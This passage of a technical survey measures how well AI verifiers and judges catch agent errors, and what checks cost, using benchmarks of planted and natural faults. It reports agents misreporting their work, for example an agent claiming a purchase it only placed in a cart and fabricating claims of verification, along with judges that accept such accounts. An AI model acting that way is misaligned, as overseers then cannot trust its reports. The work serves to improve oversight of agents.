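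Faults in the last stage did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later stages can often correct an error in a middle stage, but no stage follows the last one to correct its errors. A misread instruction in the first stage can cause errors in every later stage. Among the middle stages, those that combined more inputs were more sensitive to faults. The researchers therefore check the last stage first, then the first stage, and then the middle stages with the most inputs. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

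These measurements give the harm a failure at each stage causes, but not how often each stage fails. A check at a stage improves accuracy by roughly ε × d × h, where ε is the stage's error rate, d is the probability that the check detects an error, and h is the loss of accuracy that an error there causes. Suppose the last stage has ε = 0.01 and h = 0.8, and a middle stage has ε = 0.05 and h = 0.3. If the checks are equally good, checking the middle stage gains almost twice as much (0.015d against 0.008d), although an error there does much less harm.

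The ordering may also be different in a single agent's long run. In the failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues replayed, the largest drop in the chance of success typically came early. The last steps of a coding run may just be tidying up, whereas the last stage of a workflow writes the answer.

The harm a fault does depends on its kind as well as its position. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,868 single faults of fifteen kinds in 297 successful coding runs, after replaying each unaltered run to check that it still succeeded. Only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits did so in 44% to 50% of cases, compared with 6.7% for faults in the agent's context. Of the fifteen kinds, a duplicated retry loop caused failure most often (99.2%) and truncated context least often (0.4%).

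The share of errors that are fatal converts the rate of all errors into the rate of fatal ones. If an agent makes an error at 2% of steps and 35.7% of errors are fatal, fatal errors occur at about 0.7% of steps. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted errors match natural ones. A mixture with more lost context and fewer bad edits would give a much lower fatal share.

### Collections that keep only fatal faults

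Liu and colleagues (2026) built *Who&When Pro* to test how well language models find the cause of a failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 sets of tasks. For each run, their software exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run and then inserted a fault. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds that the replay uses stored tool results and special checks for web browsers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReCast* that the collection keeps an inserted fault only if it turned success into failure. AgentErrata, a similar collection used in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), is also built so that the planted error causes the task to fail.

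The filter makes sense for studying causes of failure, because every run it keeps contains one. It also changes the mix of faults. At the rates in *VERSE*, filtering 250 duplicated retry loops and 250 truncated contexts would leave about 248 retry loops and one truncated context.

Applying the same filter to Mohammadi's results would raise the estimates of d. Of the 300 planted faults, 125 led to the wrong refund or the wrong decision about a refund. Keeping only those would raise recall from 67% to 100% for the rules, from 86% to 98% for the step judge and from 61% to 84% for the reply-only judge. The filter would discard every repeated order lookup, every invented promise and every full-price refund without an eligibility check. A company might care about those faults even though the customer received the right amount.

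A value of d estimated from filtered faults belongs with an error rate that counts only fatal errors. Combining it with the rate of all errors would make the check look better than it is. When ε counts only fatal errors, a harmless mistake counts as a correct step, so flags on harmless mistakes must count towards f. The analyst can't estimate f from a collection of failed runs without also applying the check to the original successful runs.

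The experimenter knows where each fault was planted, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers for which step is at fault. For example, a wrong search result planted at step 10 could lead the agent to a careless decision at step 14, and correcting either step might save the run. Faults planted in the same original run also share the steps that came before them. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) excluded *Who&When Pro* from their tests partly because its published data do not identify the runs that share a beginning, so they could not treat the faults as independent. An analyst who plants ten faults in each of ten runs should calculate the uncertainty from the ten original runs, not the hundred faults.

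### Planted and natural faults

To test the judges on natural faults, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests. The rules and a test of the final outcome found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped early. The step judge flagged 6 of these 13 (46%), compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops (88%) in the same version of the experiment. With only 13 runs, the 95% interval for the natural faults is wide, from 19% to 75%, but all of it is below 88%.

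In the seven runs with natural faults that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, did nothing further, and sent a reply that read like a resolution. In a planted early stop, the agent instead tells the customer "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which plainly leaves the request open.

The difference greatly affects the quality of accepted work. The judge also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs, so it accepted 50 runs, of which 7 (14%) were faulty. Under the planted rates, d = 0.88 and f = 0, the expected share would have been about 3%. The comparison is limited because the same model acted as agent and judge, and because the rules cannot detect repeated lookups or invented promises. All four extra flags were on runs that repeated a call, so some may have been justified.

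The classifier that Duan and colleagues trained was far better at finding the planted faults in *Who&When Pro* than at finding the decisive steps in natural failures. A planted fault usually breaks one rule at one step of an otherwise perfect run, whereas a natural failure may involve several related mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that the built-in judge of a deployed food-ordering agent caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed.

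Planted faults can also carry traces of how the experimenter made them. *CatchBench* sets five conditions for using them as evidence. The fault must match a documented kind of failure, a simple program should not be able to detect the editing, and faulty and clean runs should otherwise look alike. The label must not depend on any of the detectors under test, and people must confirm that the fault is real. The researchers' first set failed because a program found every fault by looking for the mark their edits left. Their second set removed the mark, but the evidence was too weak to show that it met the first three conditions. People had not yet confirmed the faults in either set.

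The value of d for a given fault also depends on when the check runs and what it can look up. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false tool results in retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the tool reports that it has changed a booking when it has not. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again, but may do so before it tells the customer, afterwards or never. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it eventually appeared. That evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 runs and only afterwards in 27. In those 27 runs, a check that read only the recording would have had no contradiction to find at the time of first use. A check that could query the booking system would not have to wait for the evidence to appear in the recording.

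Low scores on planted faults carry over to natural faults better than high scores do. If a check receives the same input with and without a fault, it cannot detect that fault, whichever model does the judging. A rule-based program misses natural faults that its rules don't cover. A poor score on a planted fault that resembles a natural one is also a good reason to doubt the check. It is safer to treat a high score as an upper limit on d until a test on natural faults confirms it.

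An overall d depends on the mixture of faults. Mohammadi planted the six faults in equal numbers, which gives the step judge an overall recall of 86%. If half of an agent's faults were invented promises and the rest were spread evenly over the other five kinds, recall would be 59%. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as claiming to have verified something. An analyst can weight the recall for each kind of fault by its natural frequency, but this corrects only the mixture. It would not have fixed the estimate for early stops, where the planted and natural faults had the same name but looked different to the judge.

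False-alarm rates from scripted runs are the least likely to carry over to real agents, which can do a task correctly in many ways. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of steps. It caught all 50 repeated order lookups and flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the other rules had passed. Shen and colleagues found that the newest judge models they tested flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful coding runs, although some may have been real mistakes that the agent repaired. It is better to measure f on the agent's own successful runs and then plant faults in those same runs.

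## Detection probabilities on errors agents make themselves

To measure d and f on natural errors, researchers collect an agent's real runs, and experts or a program that tests the final result determine which ones succeeded. The researchers then compare these outcomes with the verdicts of a verifier, their usual term for a check that accepts or flags work. Most of the verifiers are language models. Natural errors, unlike planted faults, have the same form and frequency as the errors that occur when the check is in use. Most of these studies score whole runs, so their d and f are per run, not per step.

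### Reading d and f from published scores

Many papers score a verifier on how well it recognises success, so "positive" means a successful run. The true-negative rate, the share of failed runs that the verifier rejects, is therefore d. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of successful runs that it accepts, so f is one minus recall. Mistaking recall for d would give a perfect score to a verifier that accepts every run.

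Some papers give only the precision P and recall R for success. To get d from these, a reader also needs the success rate of the runs, s. The verifier correctly accepts a share sR of all runs and wrongly accepts a further sR(1 − P)/P. Dividing the wrongly accepted share by the share of runs that failed gives the probability of missing a failure, so

d = 1 − sR(1 − P) / [P(1 − s)].

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges and of the rule-based programs that normally score web tasks. Six experts labeled 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of these tasks. One set, WebArena, uses copies of ordinary sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The published percentages for WebArena correspond to the following counts for a GPT-4o judge and for the rules.

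| Verdict | 191 failed runs | 119 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge: flagged | 146 | 13 |
| GPT-4o judge: accepted | 45 | 106 |
| Rules: flagged | 174 | 55 |
| Rules: accepted | 17 | 64 |

The judge therefore has d = 76% and f = 11%, and the rules have d = 91% and f = 46%. Over all five sets, the rules flagged 44% of successful runs. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rules reject "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because they require the park's name alone.

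The judge's mistakes were mostly the opposite. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Lù and colleagues found that judges readily accept an agent's account of what it did, even when the account is wrong.

Comparing a check's precision with the fault rate quickly shows whether the check detects anything. A GPT-4o mini judge in the same study also checked for side effects, such as buying products the user had not asked for. A positive here is a fault, so the judge's recall of 71% is d. But its precision was only 7.2%, and the published figures imply that about 6.5% of the runs had side effects. A flag hardly changed the probability of a fault, because the judge also flagged about 64% of the runs without one.

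### How often models approve failed work

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested 14 models as verifiers of about 1,300 agent runs. The runs came from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, and OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agents succeeded in 47% of the VisualWebArena runs and 22% of the OSWorld runs. The reference outcomes came from the test sets' own scripts, after the researchers corrected clear mistakes in the VisualWebArena scripts.

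Every model approved too many runs. The researchers report detection rates as low as 50% in their summary, but the smaller models did worse. In their two-stage remedy, the model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good run should involve. It then judges the actual run against that description. The table gives d and f for five of the models with an ordinary prompt and with the two-stage method. The last column is the factor (1 − d)/(1 − f), by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a run has failed.

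| Verifier | d, ordinary → two-stage | f, ordinary → two-stage | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 4% → 10% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% → 65% | 4% → 8% | 0.63 → 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 6% → 12% | 0.48 → 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 10% → 13% | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 14% → 15% | 0.26 → 0.15 |

The two-stage method raised d for every model, by up to 25 percentage points, and usually raised f as well. Some of the extra flags may be justified. For example, suppose an agent is told to buy the cheapest product and buys the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest. A script passes the run, but a strict verifier flags it because the agent never compared prices. This flag counts as a false alarm because the verifier is scored against the script.

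A low d matters most when an agent often fails. On OSWorld, where 78% of the runs failed, a verifier that reasoned step by step before its verdict caught 63% of the failed runs (d) and wrongly rejected 3% of the successful ones (f). As a result, 57% of the runs it accepted had failed. The two-stage version reduced this to 42%, which is still far too high for unattended work.

Majority voting raised d on VisualWebArena only from 47% to 48%, because the model approved the typical failed run more often than not, and a vote reinforces the more common answer. Adding a third verdict to "success" and "failure" helped more. It raised d from 36% to 47% by letting the model choose "partial success", which counted as failure.

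Andrade and colleagues also gave the verifier's comments to the agent while it worked. The agent's success rate on VisualWebArena rose from 45% to 46% with the ordinary verifier and to 54% with the two-stage one. The ordinary verifier had recognised over 90% of successful runs, but this helped little because the agent needed feedback on its failures.

### Scores for single steps

Verifier scores for individual steps are harder to convert into detection probabilities. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on the 8,509 human step labels in *AgentProcessBench*. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels and was right about the first error in 65.8% of runs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 71.0% and 57.5%.

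These figures are less impressive than they look because most steps are correct. Based on the published label shares, a verifier that called every step correct would match about 63% of the labels overall and 77% on the BFCL tool-calling tasks. Only a few of the 20 models did better than 77% on those tasks.

A single accuracy figure also fits many pairs of d and f. If a third of steps are harmful, an accuracy of 80% could mean d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, or d = 0.9 and f = 0.25. Because the labels also mark inherited errors as harmful, a verifier's accuracy rises when it recognises the later consequences of an error it missed. Deciding where to place checks requires d for the first error, and the lower first-error score suggests that first errors are harder to detect. These models date from early 2026 or before, so it is best to repeat the test with the model that will do the checking.

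Other tests require the verifier to choose the better of two actions. Each test case in *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a correct tool call with a plausible wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Many open-weight models scored below 55%. Even a high score does not give d or f, because a verifier can prefer the correct call and still accept both.

### Programs with something exact to compare

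A program that compares exact values with a trusted source can raise very few false alarms. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that research a company's accounts, analyse them, write a report and review it. They placed programs called gates between the agents to compare each number with reference values. Of the gates' 266 interventions, only one rejected a correct number.

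One in 266 is the share of flags that were false alarms, which is one minus precision. To get f, divide the number of false alarms by the number of correct figures the gates examined. If they examined 2,000 correct figures, one false alarm would give f = 0.05%. But 266 is also the number of planted errors the gates caught, so the count may omit false alarms elsewhere in the reports.

The errors came from a script rather than from the agent itself. The script changed 346 numbers in the first agent's output, most of them by 15% to 40%, and the reference values included that output before the change. A company checking a live run would have the filings but no error-free copy of the agent's output. The gates caught 77% of the errors under these favourable conditions.

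### How often a flag is right

If a share φ of the checked items is faulty, a check correctly flags a share φd of all items and wrongly flags (1 − φ)f. Precision is therefore

φd / [φd + (1 − φ)f].

Suppose the per-step error rate ε is 0.01, the detection probability d is 0.8 and the false-positive rate f is 0.05. If a check examines every step, 1,000 steps contain 10 errors on average, of which it flags 8. It also flags about 50 of the 990 correct steps, so only 14% of its flags are correct. If the check instead examines blocks of 20 steps, 18% of blocks (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain an error. With the same d and f per block, 78% of flags are correct.

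The same d and f are harder to achieve when checking a block. If a judge checks each of the 20 steps, has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each correct step, and flags the block when it flags any step, it flags 64% of the correct blocks. Precision is then about 24%. The detection probability may also fall when the check comes later. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, a GPT-4o judge found 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 51% in the final report, where the wrong numbers had become part of calculations and prose.

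Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured d and f for programs and models that look for invented or incorrect references in scientific papers. Their dataset has 2,526 bibliography entries, and they assume that about 2% of the citations in real submissions are faulty. The table gives d and f for six verifiers. The last two columns, calculated from d and f at a 2% fault rate, show the share of flags that are correct and the share of accepted citations that are still faulty.

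| Verifier | d | f | Precision | Faulty share of accepted citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that looks up the paper's identifier (DOI) | 22% | 4% | 9% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 0.6% |

The highest precision of any verifier is 16%, so at least five of every six flags are false alarms. The best verifier depends on what happens after a flag. If a person has to look up every flagged citation, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best choice because it raises the fewest false alarms per fault found, although it misses half the faults. If a flag only makes an agent repeat a quick search, Claude Opus 4.7 is better because it misses far fewer faults.

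GPT-5.1 had such a high f with database searches because it tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues did better with their own program, which passed only uncertain entries to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination had d = 99% and f = 4%, for a precision of about 35%. They regard these results as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

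The false-alarm rates in the table are also unstable. In a smaller experiment, changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's f by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 had an f of 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September, on the same entries. GPT-5.1's f rose from 41% to 76% on papers that were mostly too recent to be in its training data. The values of d should also be treated with caution, because the researchers made most of the faulty entries by altering real references or having a model invent them, and only 108 come from published papers.

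### Estimating an error rate with an imperfect labeller

An unreliable judge can still help to estimate how common faults are if someone has measured its d and f. When a share φ of items is faulty, the judge flags a share φd + (1 − φ)f of them. Solving for φ gives

true rate = (flag rate − f) / (d − f).

If a judge with d = 0.8 and f = 0.05 flags 12% of runs, the implied true fault rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction works best for whole runs. Using it to estimate ε requires steps that all begin from a correct state, so that none of the errors are inherited from earlier steps.

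The correction becomes unreliable when the true error rate is low. A judge with these values would flag 5.75% of steps if 1% were wrong, and about 86% of those flags would be false alarms. If the analyst believed f to be 4% instead of 5%, the estimated error rate would be 2.3%, and if they believed it to be 6%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring an f of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled correct steps, and even that isn't precise enough here. The correction also fails when d is close to f, because dividing by a small difference magnifies errors in the inputs.

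It also requires d and f to be the same for the new runs as for the runs used to measure them. The table shows how much this matters for the WebArena results by applying the GPT-4o judge's overall values of d = 76% and f = 11% to each of the four agents separately.

| Agent | Success rate, experts | Success rate, judge | Success rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55% | 64% | 62% |
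| GPT-4o | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 28% | 6% |

The correction recovers the average over all four agents exactly, because d and f come from the same runs. It improves the estimates for three of the agents but makes the estimate for Llama 3.3 much worse. Each agent has fewer than 80 runs, so some of this is chance, but Llama's failures were probably also easier for the judge to recognise than Qwen's. An analyst who changes the agent should therefore measure d and f again before using the correction.

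### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

A verifier that checks every step is more likely to flag a run that would have succeeded. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05 per step and independent false alarms, 64% of correct 20-step runs are flagged at least once. When a flag stops the run or calls a person, the false-alarm rate should be controlled over the whole run.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that works with any verifier that gives a score after each step. The user first collects runs with known outcomes and the verifier's scores for them. For each step number, a simple statistical model fitted to some of these runs estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. This likelihood ratio rises as evidence of failure accumulates.

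The user then records the highest ratio reached by each successful run among those set aside. To flag at most 10% of successful runs, the alarm threshold has to exceed about 90% of these maxima. The method sets it somewhat higher to allow for the limited number of runs. It then flags a new run as soon as the run's ratio passes the threshold. Because the threshold is based on each run's maximum, the 10% limit applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

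With the researchers' settings, choosthe threshold requires at least 49 successful runs for a limit of 10% and at least 116 for a limit of 5%. Learning the likelihood ratio requires additional runs. In practice, they found a few hundred runs sufficient. On HotpotQA questions with a limit of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of good ones. A simpler rule, flagging any run whose chance of success the verifier estimated at below 40%, caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of good ones. Setting a safe threshold on the raw scores, without the likelihood ratio, flagged 12% of good runs but caught only 36% of failing ones.

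The guarantee covers only f, and only for runs like those used for calibration, so a new agent or a different mix of tasks requires new calibration runs. A weak verifier will still miss most failures at a strict limit. An early flag is a prediction that the run will fail, so it doesn't identify which step went wrong.

### Blind spots that agent and verifier share

A verifier is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread a refund policy in the same way, the verifier approves the steps that the agent got wrong. Anchan and Sen write the effective detection probability as q(1 − ρ), where q is the verifier's nominal recall and ρ is the probability that the verifier shares the cause of the agent's error. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.25, the effective d is 0.6. In the single-step example with ε = 0.05 and f = 0.1, this raises the share of accepted steps that are wrong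 from 1.2% to 2.3%.

Anchan and Sen assumed values for ρ and did not measure it. An analyst who measures d on the agent's own errors does not need ρ, because d then already reflects any shared blind spots. Adjusting for ρ matters when d comes from planted faults or from another agent's mistakes.

Different models miss some of the same errors. Singh and Pawar had four models look for the same 346 planted errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84 and Qwen3.5-397B missed 45. If their misses were independent, the number of errors missed by both would have been about 11, but it was 25. Qwen caught 87% of the errors overall but only 70% of those that DeepSeek missed. Across all six pairs of models, joint misses were 1.6 to 2.4 times as common as independence would predict. Both models in each pair were verifiers, so these results are only indirect evidence about an agent and its verifier.

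Much of the overlap probably arises because some errors are hard for any model to catch. The models caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be 13% too high and still look plausible. No model can reliably recognise such an error without the company's accounts. Andrade and colleagues likewise found that models approved too much even when the agent used a model from a different family and the verifier saw none of the agent's text. Choosing a verifier from another developer is therefore unlikely to be enough.

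Giving the verifier different information helps more. In the first agent's output, the GPT-4o judge missed 28% of the planted errors and a program with the reference values missed 8%. The two missed the same 2.3% of errors, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. In the final report, they missed the same 24%, compared with an expected 16%. By then many of the altered numbers appeared only in derived figures and prose, where neither the judge nor the program could recognise them.

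## Measuring what a check costs in tokens, money and time

Measuring the check cost, c, requires only a log of what the agent and the checker use, not labelled runs. The main difficulty is counting everything they use.

### What to count

Providers charge more for the tokens a checking model writes than for the tokens it reads. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which checks mathematical proofs with GPT-5.4 mini, lists prices of $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. Written tokens include the model's reasoning, which providers often hide but still charge for, so counting only the tokens in the visible verdict can miss most of the cost. In Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, the 14B step judge read an average of 1,013 tokens per run and wrote 391. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, the written tokens would make up 70% of the cost.

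A check may also call tools, such as a paid search service or a set of software tests that occupies a server for ten minutes. If the agent waits for the result, the check also makes the run longer. People who host their own open-weight models pay for hardware instead of tokens. *Sherlock* calculates a price per token by dividing the hourly price of the graphics processors by the number of tokens they actually process in an hour. A checker whose processors are idle half the time therefore costs twice as much per token as one whose processors are always busy.

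A proxy, a program that passes requests from the agent to the model, can collect the token counts. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, used a proxy to record each request under the run that issued it. To get c, the analyst must also mark each request as a step or a check.

The interval formula already includes the steps an agent redoes after a real error, so adding them to c would count them twice. The formula leaves out false alarms. If a false alarm makes the agent redo a segment, and the false-alarm rate per check, f, doesn't depend on the interval, the total cost rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f) at every interval, so k* doesn't change.

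Human time spent on false alarms belongs in c. Suppose a step and a check each cost 5 cents, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and a person earning $60 an hour needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Each false alarm costs $5, which adds about 25 cents to the average check and raises c from 1 to 6. With ε = 0.01, this roughly doubles the best interval. The person also spends time on real faults, but the number of real faults depends mostly on the agent, not on how often the checks run.

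### Dividing by the cost of a step

In a set of runs, c is the average cost of a check divided by the average cost of a step. Both costs must be in the same unit, and c can differ between units. *Pseudo-Formalization* compared a single grading call with a longer method that rewrites each proof in a more formal style and verifies it block by block. Over 1,600 gradings, the single call cost $30.07 and the longer method cost $264.24, or 8.8 times as much, while using 13.9 times as many tokens. The ratio in dollars is lower because output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, made up 29% of the longer method's tokens, compared with 60% of the single call's.

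The best interval depends on c, the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of a step, and not on the price in dollars. If a step costs 4 cents and a check 2 cents, c is 0.5. If the provider halves its prices, c is still 0.5 and every arrangement costs half as much, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. Moving only the checks to a cheaper model does lower c, and cutting the cost of a check to a quarter roughly halves the best interval. When token prices fall and wages do not, the human part of c grows, and a low false-alarm rate becomes more valuable.

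### A context that grows

The number of tokens a check uses depends on how much of the run it reads. Suppose a task statement has 1,000 tokens and each of 50 steps adds 400. A checker that rereads everything after step i reads 1,000 + 400i tokens. This adds up to 560,000 tokens if it checks after every step and 65,000 if it checks every 10 steps. A checker that reads only the task statement and the steps since the last check reads 70,000 tokens if it checks after every step and 25,000 if it checks every 10 steps.

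The agent usually rereads its history at every step too, which takes 540,000 tokens in this example, or an average of 10,800 per step. Counting only tokens read, c is therefore 1.04 for a check of everything after every step and 0.13 for a check of only the new material. For the full check, the ratio stays close to 1 for most of the run because the check and the step grow together. For the check of new material, it falls from 1.4 at the first step to 0.07 at the last, so these checks can be more frequent late in the run.

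Reading less can lower the detection probability. In the ledger, a checker that sees only transactions 41 to 50 can't verify the release of a hold placed in transaction 12. Supplying the open holds along with the new transactions would solve this while adding few tokens.

Shortening the agent's context can save enough tokens to offset those used by checks. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the previous answer. When every prompt included the whole history and there were no checks, the model read 35,124 tokens per chain and got every problem right in 65 of 70 chains. When each prompt included only the earlier answer it needed, and a check followed each problem, the model read 3,217 tokens per chain and got every problem right in all 70.

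### Prompt caching

Prompt caching makes much of this rereading cheaper. The provider stores its processing of text that a model has already read and charges less when the same text is sent again. For GPT-5.4 mini, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price. The table gives the cost of reading in the 50-step example as an equivalent number of full-price tokens.

| What the checker reads | After every step | Every 10 steps |
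|---|---|---|
| Everything, no caching | 560,000 | 65,000 |
| Everything, with caching | 74,900 | 25,400 |
| Statement and new material, no caching | 70,000 | 25,000 |
| Statement and new material, with caching | 25,900 | 21,400 |

Caching also makes the agent's steps cheaper, cutting the agent's reading from 540,000 tokens to the equivalent of 72,540. As a result, c is still about 1 when everything is checked after every step. For a check of the new material, c rises from 0.13 to 0.36, because most of what that check reads is new and gets no discount.

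The caching discount applies only to the part of a prompt that matches an earlier prompt from the first token on. If the checker's prompt begins with something that changes, such as the step number, the whole prompt costs full price in every check. Stable prompts save a lot of money. *Veritas* used 97.0 million prompt tokens and 2.5 million written tokens on 58 τ²-Bench tasks, with a cache hit rate of 93% to 94%. If that is the share of prompt tokens that came from the cache, the prompts would cost about $12 at GPT-5.4 mini's prices, compared with $73 without caching. The written tokens would still cost $11, so their share of the bill would rise from 13% to about half.

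Caching also narrows the gap between the two ways of prompting an agent. In a preliminary set of the mathematics chains, Zhao and colleagues found that prompts with the whole history used 11.0 times as many input tokens as prompts with only the necessary answer. The ratio was 3.05 for tokens that a cache would not cover.

### Fixed and proportional costs

The cost of most checks has a fixed part and a part that grows with the segment. Let a check of k steps cost c₀ + mk, where c₀ is the fixed part and m is the cost per step examined. The cost per step of progress is then

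(1 + m + c₀/k)(1 − ε)^(−k) = (1 + m) · (1 + c₀/[(1 + m)k]) · (1 − ε)^(−k).

The factor 1 + m is the same for every k. The rest is the original formula with c₀/(1 + m) in place of c, so the square-root rule still holds, as Zhao and colleagues showed. If c₀ is zero, only (1 + m)(1 − ε)^(−k) remains. This grows with k, so a purely proportional cost favours checking every step. Ten checks of one step then cost the same as one check of ten steps, and they find an error sooner.

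An analyst can separate the fixed cost of a check, c₀, from its cost per step, m, by running the checker on segments of several lengths and fitting a straight line to the costs. Using the total cost of a check as c makes the calculated interval too long. For example, with ε = 0.05, c₀ = 1 and m = 0.2, the best interval is 3.6 steps, but an analyst who measured a total cost of 1.8 on four-step segments and used it as c would calculate 5.1 steps.

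In the 50-step example with ε = 0.01, a check that rereads everything has a fixed cost of 1.02 and a per-step cost of 0.02 without caching, because most of what it reads is old. The best interval between checks is 9.5 steps. Caching changes the two costs to 0.76 and 0.27 and shortens the best interval to 7.4 steps. For a check that reads only the new material, the best interval is 2.9 steps without caching and 2.3 with it. These figures count only reading. Writing a verdict adds to the fixed cost and lengthens the interval. Checks with no fixed cost are probably rare, since even a check of one step involves reading the instructions and writing a verdict.

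### Measured costs

Published values of c vary widely. Zhao and colleagues measured c = 0.874 in tokens for a check that answered only yes or no. *Sherlock* tested several kinds of verifier on single outputs, including criticism by the same model, criticism by a larger model, a vote among several answers, and a debate between models. Adding one verifier increased the cost by up to 53.2 times on coding tasks and the time by up to 28.9 times on instruction-following tasks. With ε = 0.01, raising c from 1 to 53 would lengthen the best interval from 9.5 to 51 steps.

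These are the most extreme results from different tasks. The ordinary steps also needed little compute, because they used a model with 8 billion parameters, while the larger critic had 70 billion and ran on twice as many processors. Verifiers that used more compute were not always more accurate, and checking sometimes lowered accuracy.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares whole runs of an ordinary customer-service agent with runs of versions in which the same model also planned each action and verified it before execution. Across two models and two kinds of task, the versions with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Tokens rose more than calls because the plans and verdicts stayed in the context, so later calls had longer inputs. The planner accounts for part of the increase, so the figures don't give c for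 the verifier alone. The token counts come from the logged messages, which leave out the tool descriptions that the serving software adds, so the true totals are higher.

Retries added little to the total. More than 95% of the 2,414 sequences of rejections ended after a single rejection. Only 28 runs reached the limit of three consecutive rejections, and one of them succeeded. The verifier returned the same reason all three times, so a higher limit would mainly have added cost.

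Kim and colleagues estimated that checking a citation entry with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as checking it with a rule-based program. Models that could search databases made 2.0 to 2.9 calls per entry and cost two to five times as much again. Most single-call models took 1 to 10 seconds per entry, but DeepSeek-R1 took about 19 because it reasons at length before answering.

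The cost of human time can easily exceed all of this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 citations are correct and a person needs two minutes to clear each false alarm. At the false-alarm rates that Kim and colleagues measured, that person would spend 1.6 hours clearing false alarms from Gemini 2.5 Pro, five hours on those from Claude Opus 4.7, and nearly 16 hours on those from GPT-5.1 with database searches.

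### Voting and combined checks

Majority voting multiplies the cost by the number of votes. Mohammadi's step judge, which gained nothing measurable from voting, took 10.4 seconds per run with one verdict and 30.2 seconds with three. Running the three samples in parallel could shorten the wait but would use as many tokens. Asking for a third verdict only when the first two disagree would be cheaper and give the same results. All three verdicts agreed on 357 of the 400 runs, so this rule would have needed about 2.07 verdicts per run on average.

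A different kind of check often catches more errors for the same money. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared voting with a structured method that splits a mathematical proof into parts, proposes possible errors and tests each one. Both used about 128,000 tokens per proof, including reasoning tokens, and were allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. Voting caught 41% of the wrong proofs, while the structured method caught 86%.

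Another way to save is to run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on doubtful cases. The average cost is the cost of the cheap check plus the share of doubtful cases times the cost of the expensive one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a combined check that sent 29.9% of claims to a leading language model. It cost 61 times as much as the cheap check alone, which implies that the expensive check cost about 200 times as much as the cheap one. Accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of unsupported claims that passed fell from 23% to 19%, but the evidence for that improvement was borderline. A combined check may look economical compared with the expensive check alone, so it is worth comparing it with the cheap check too.

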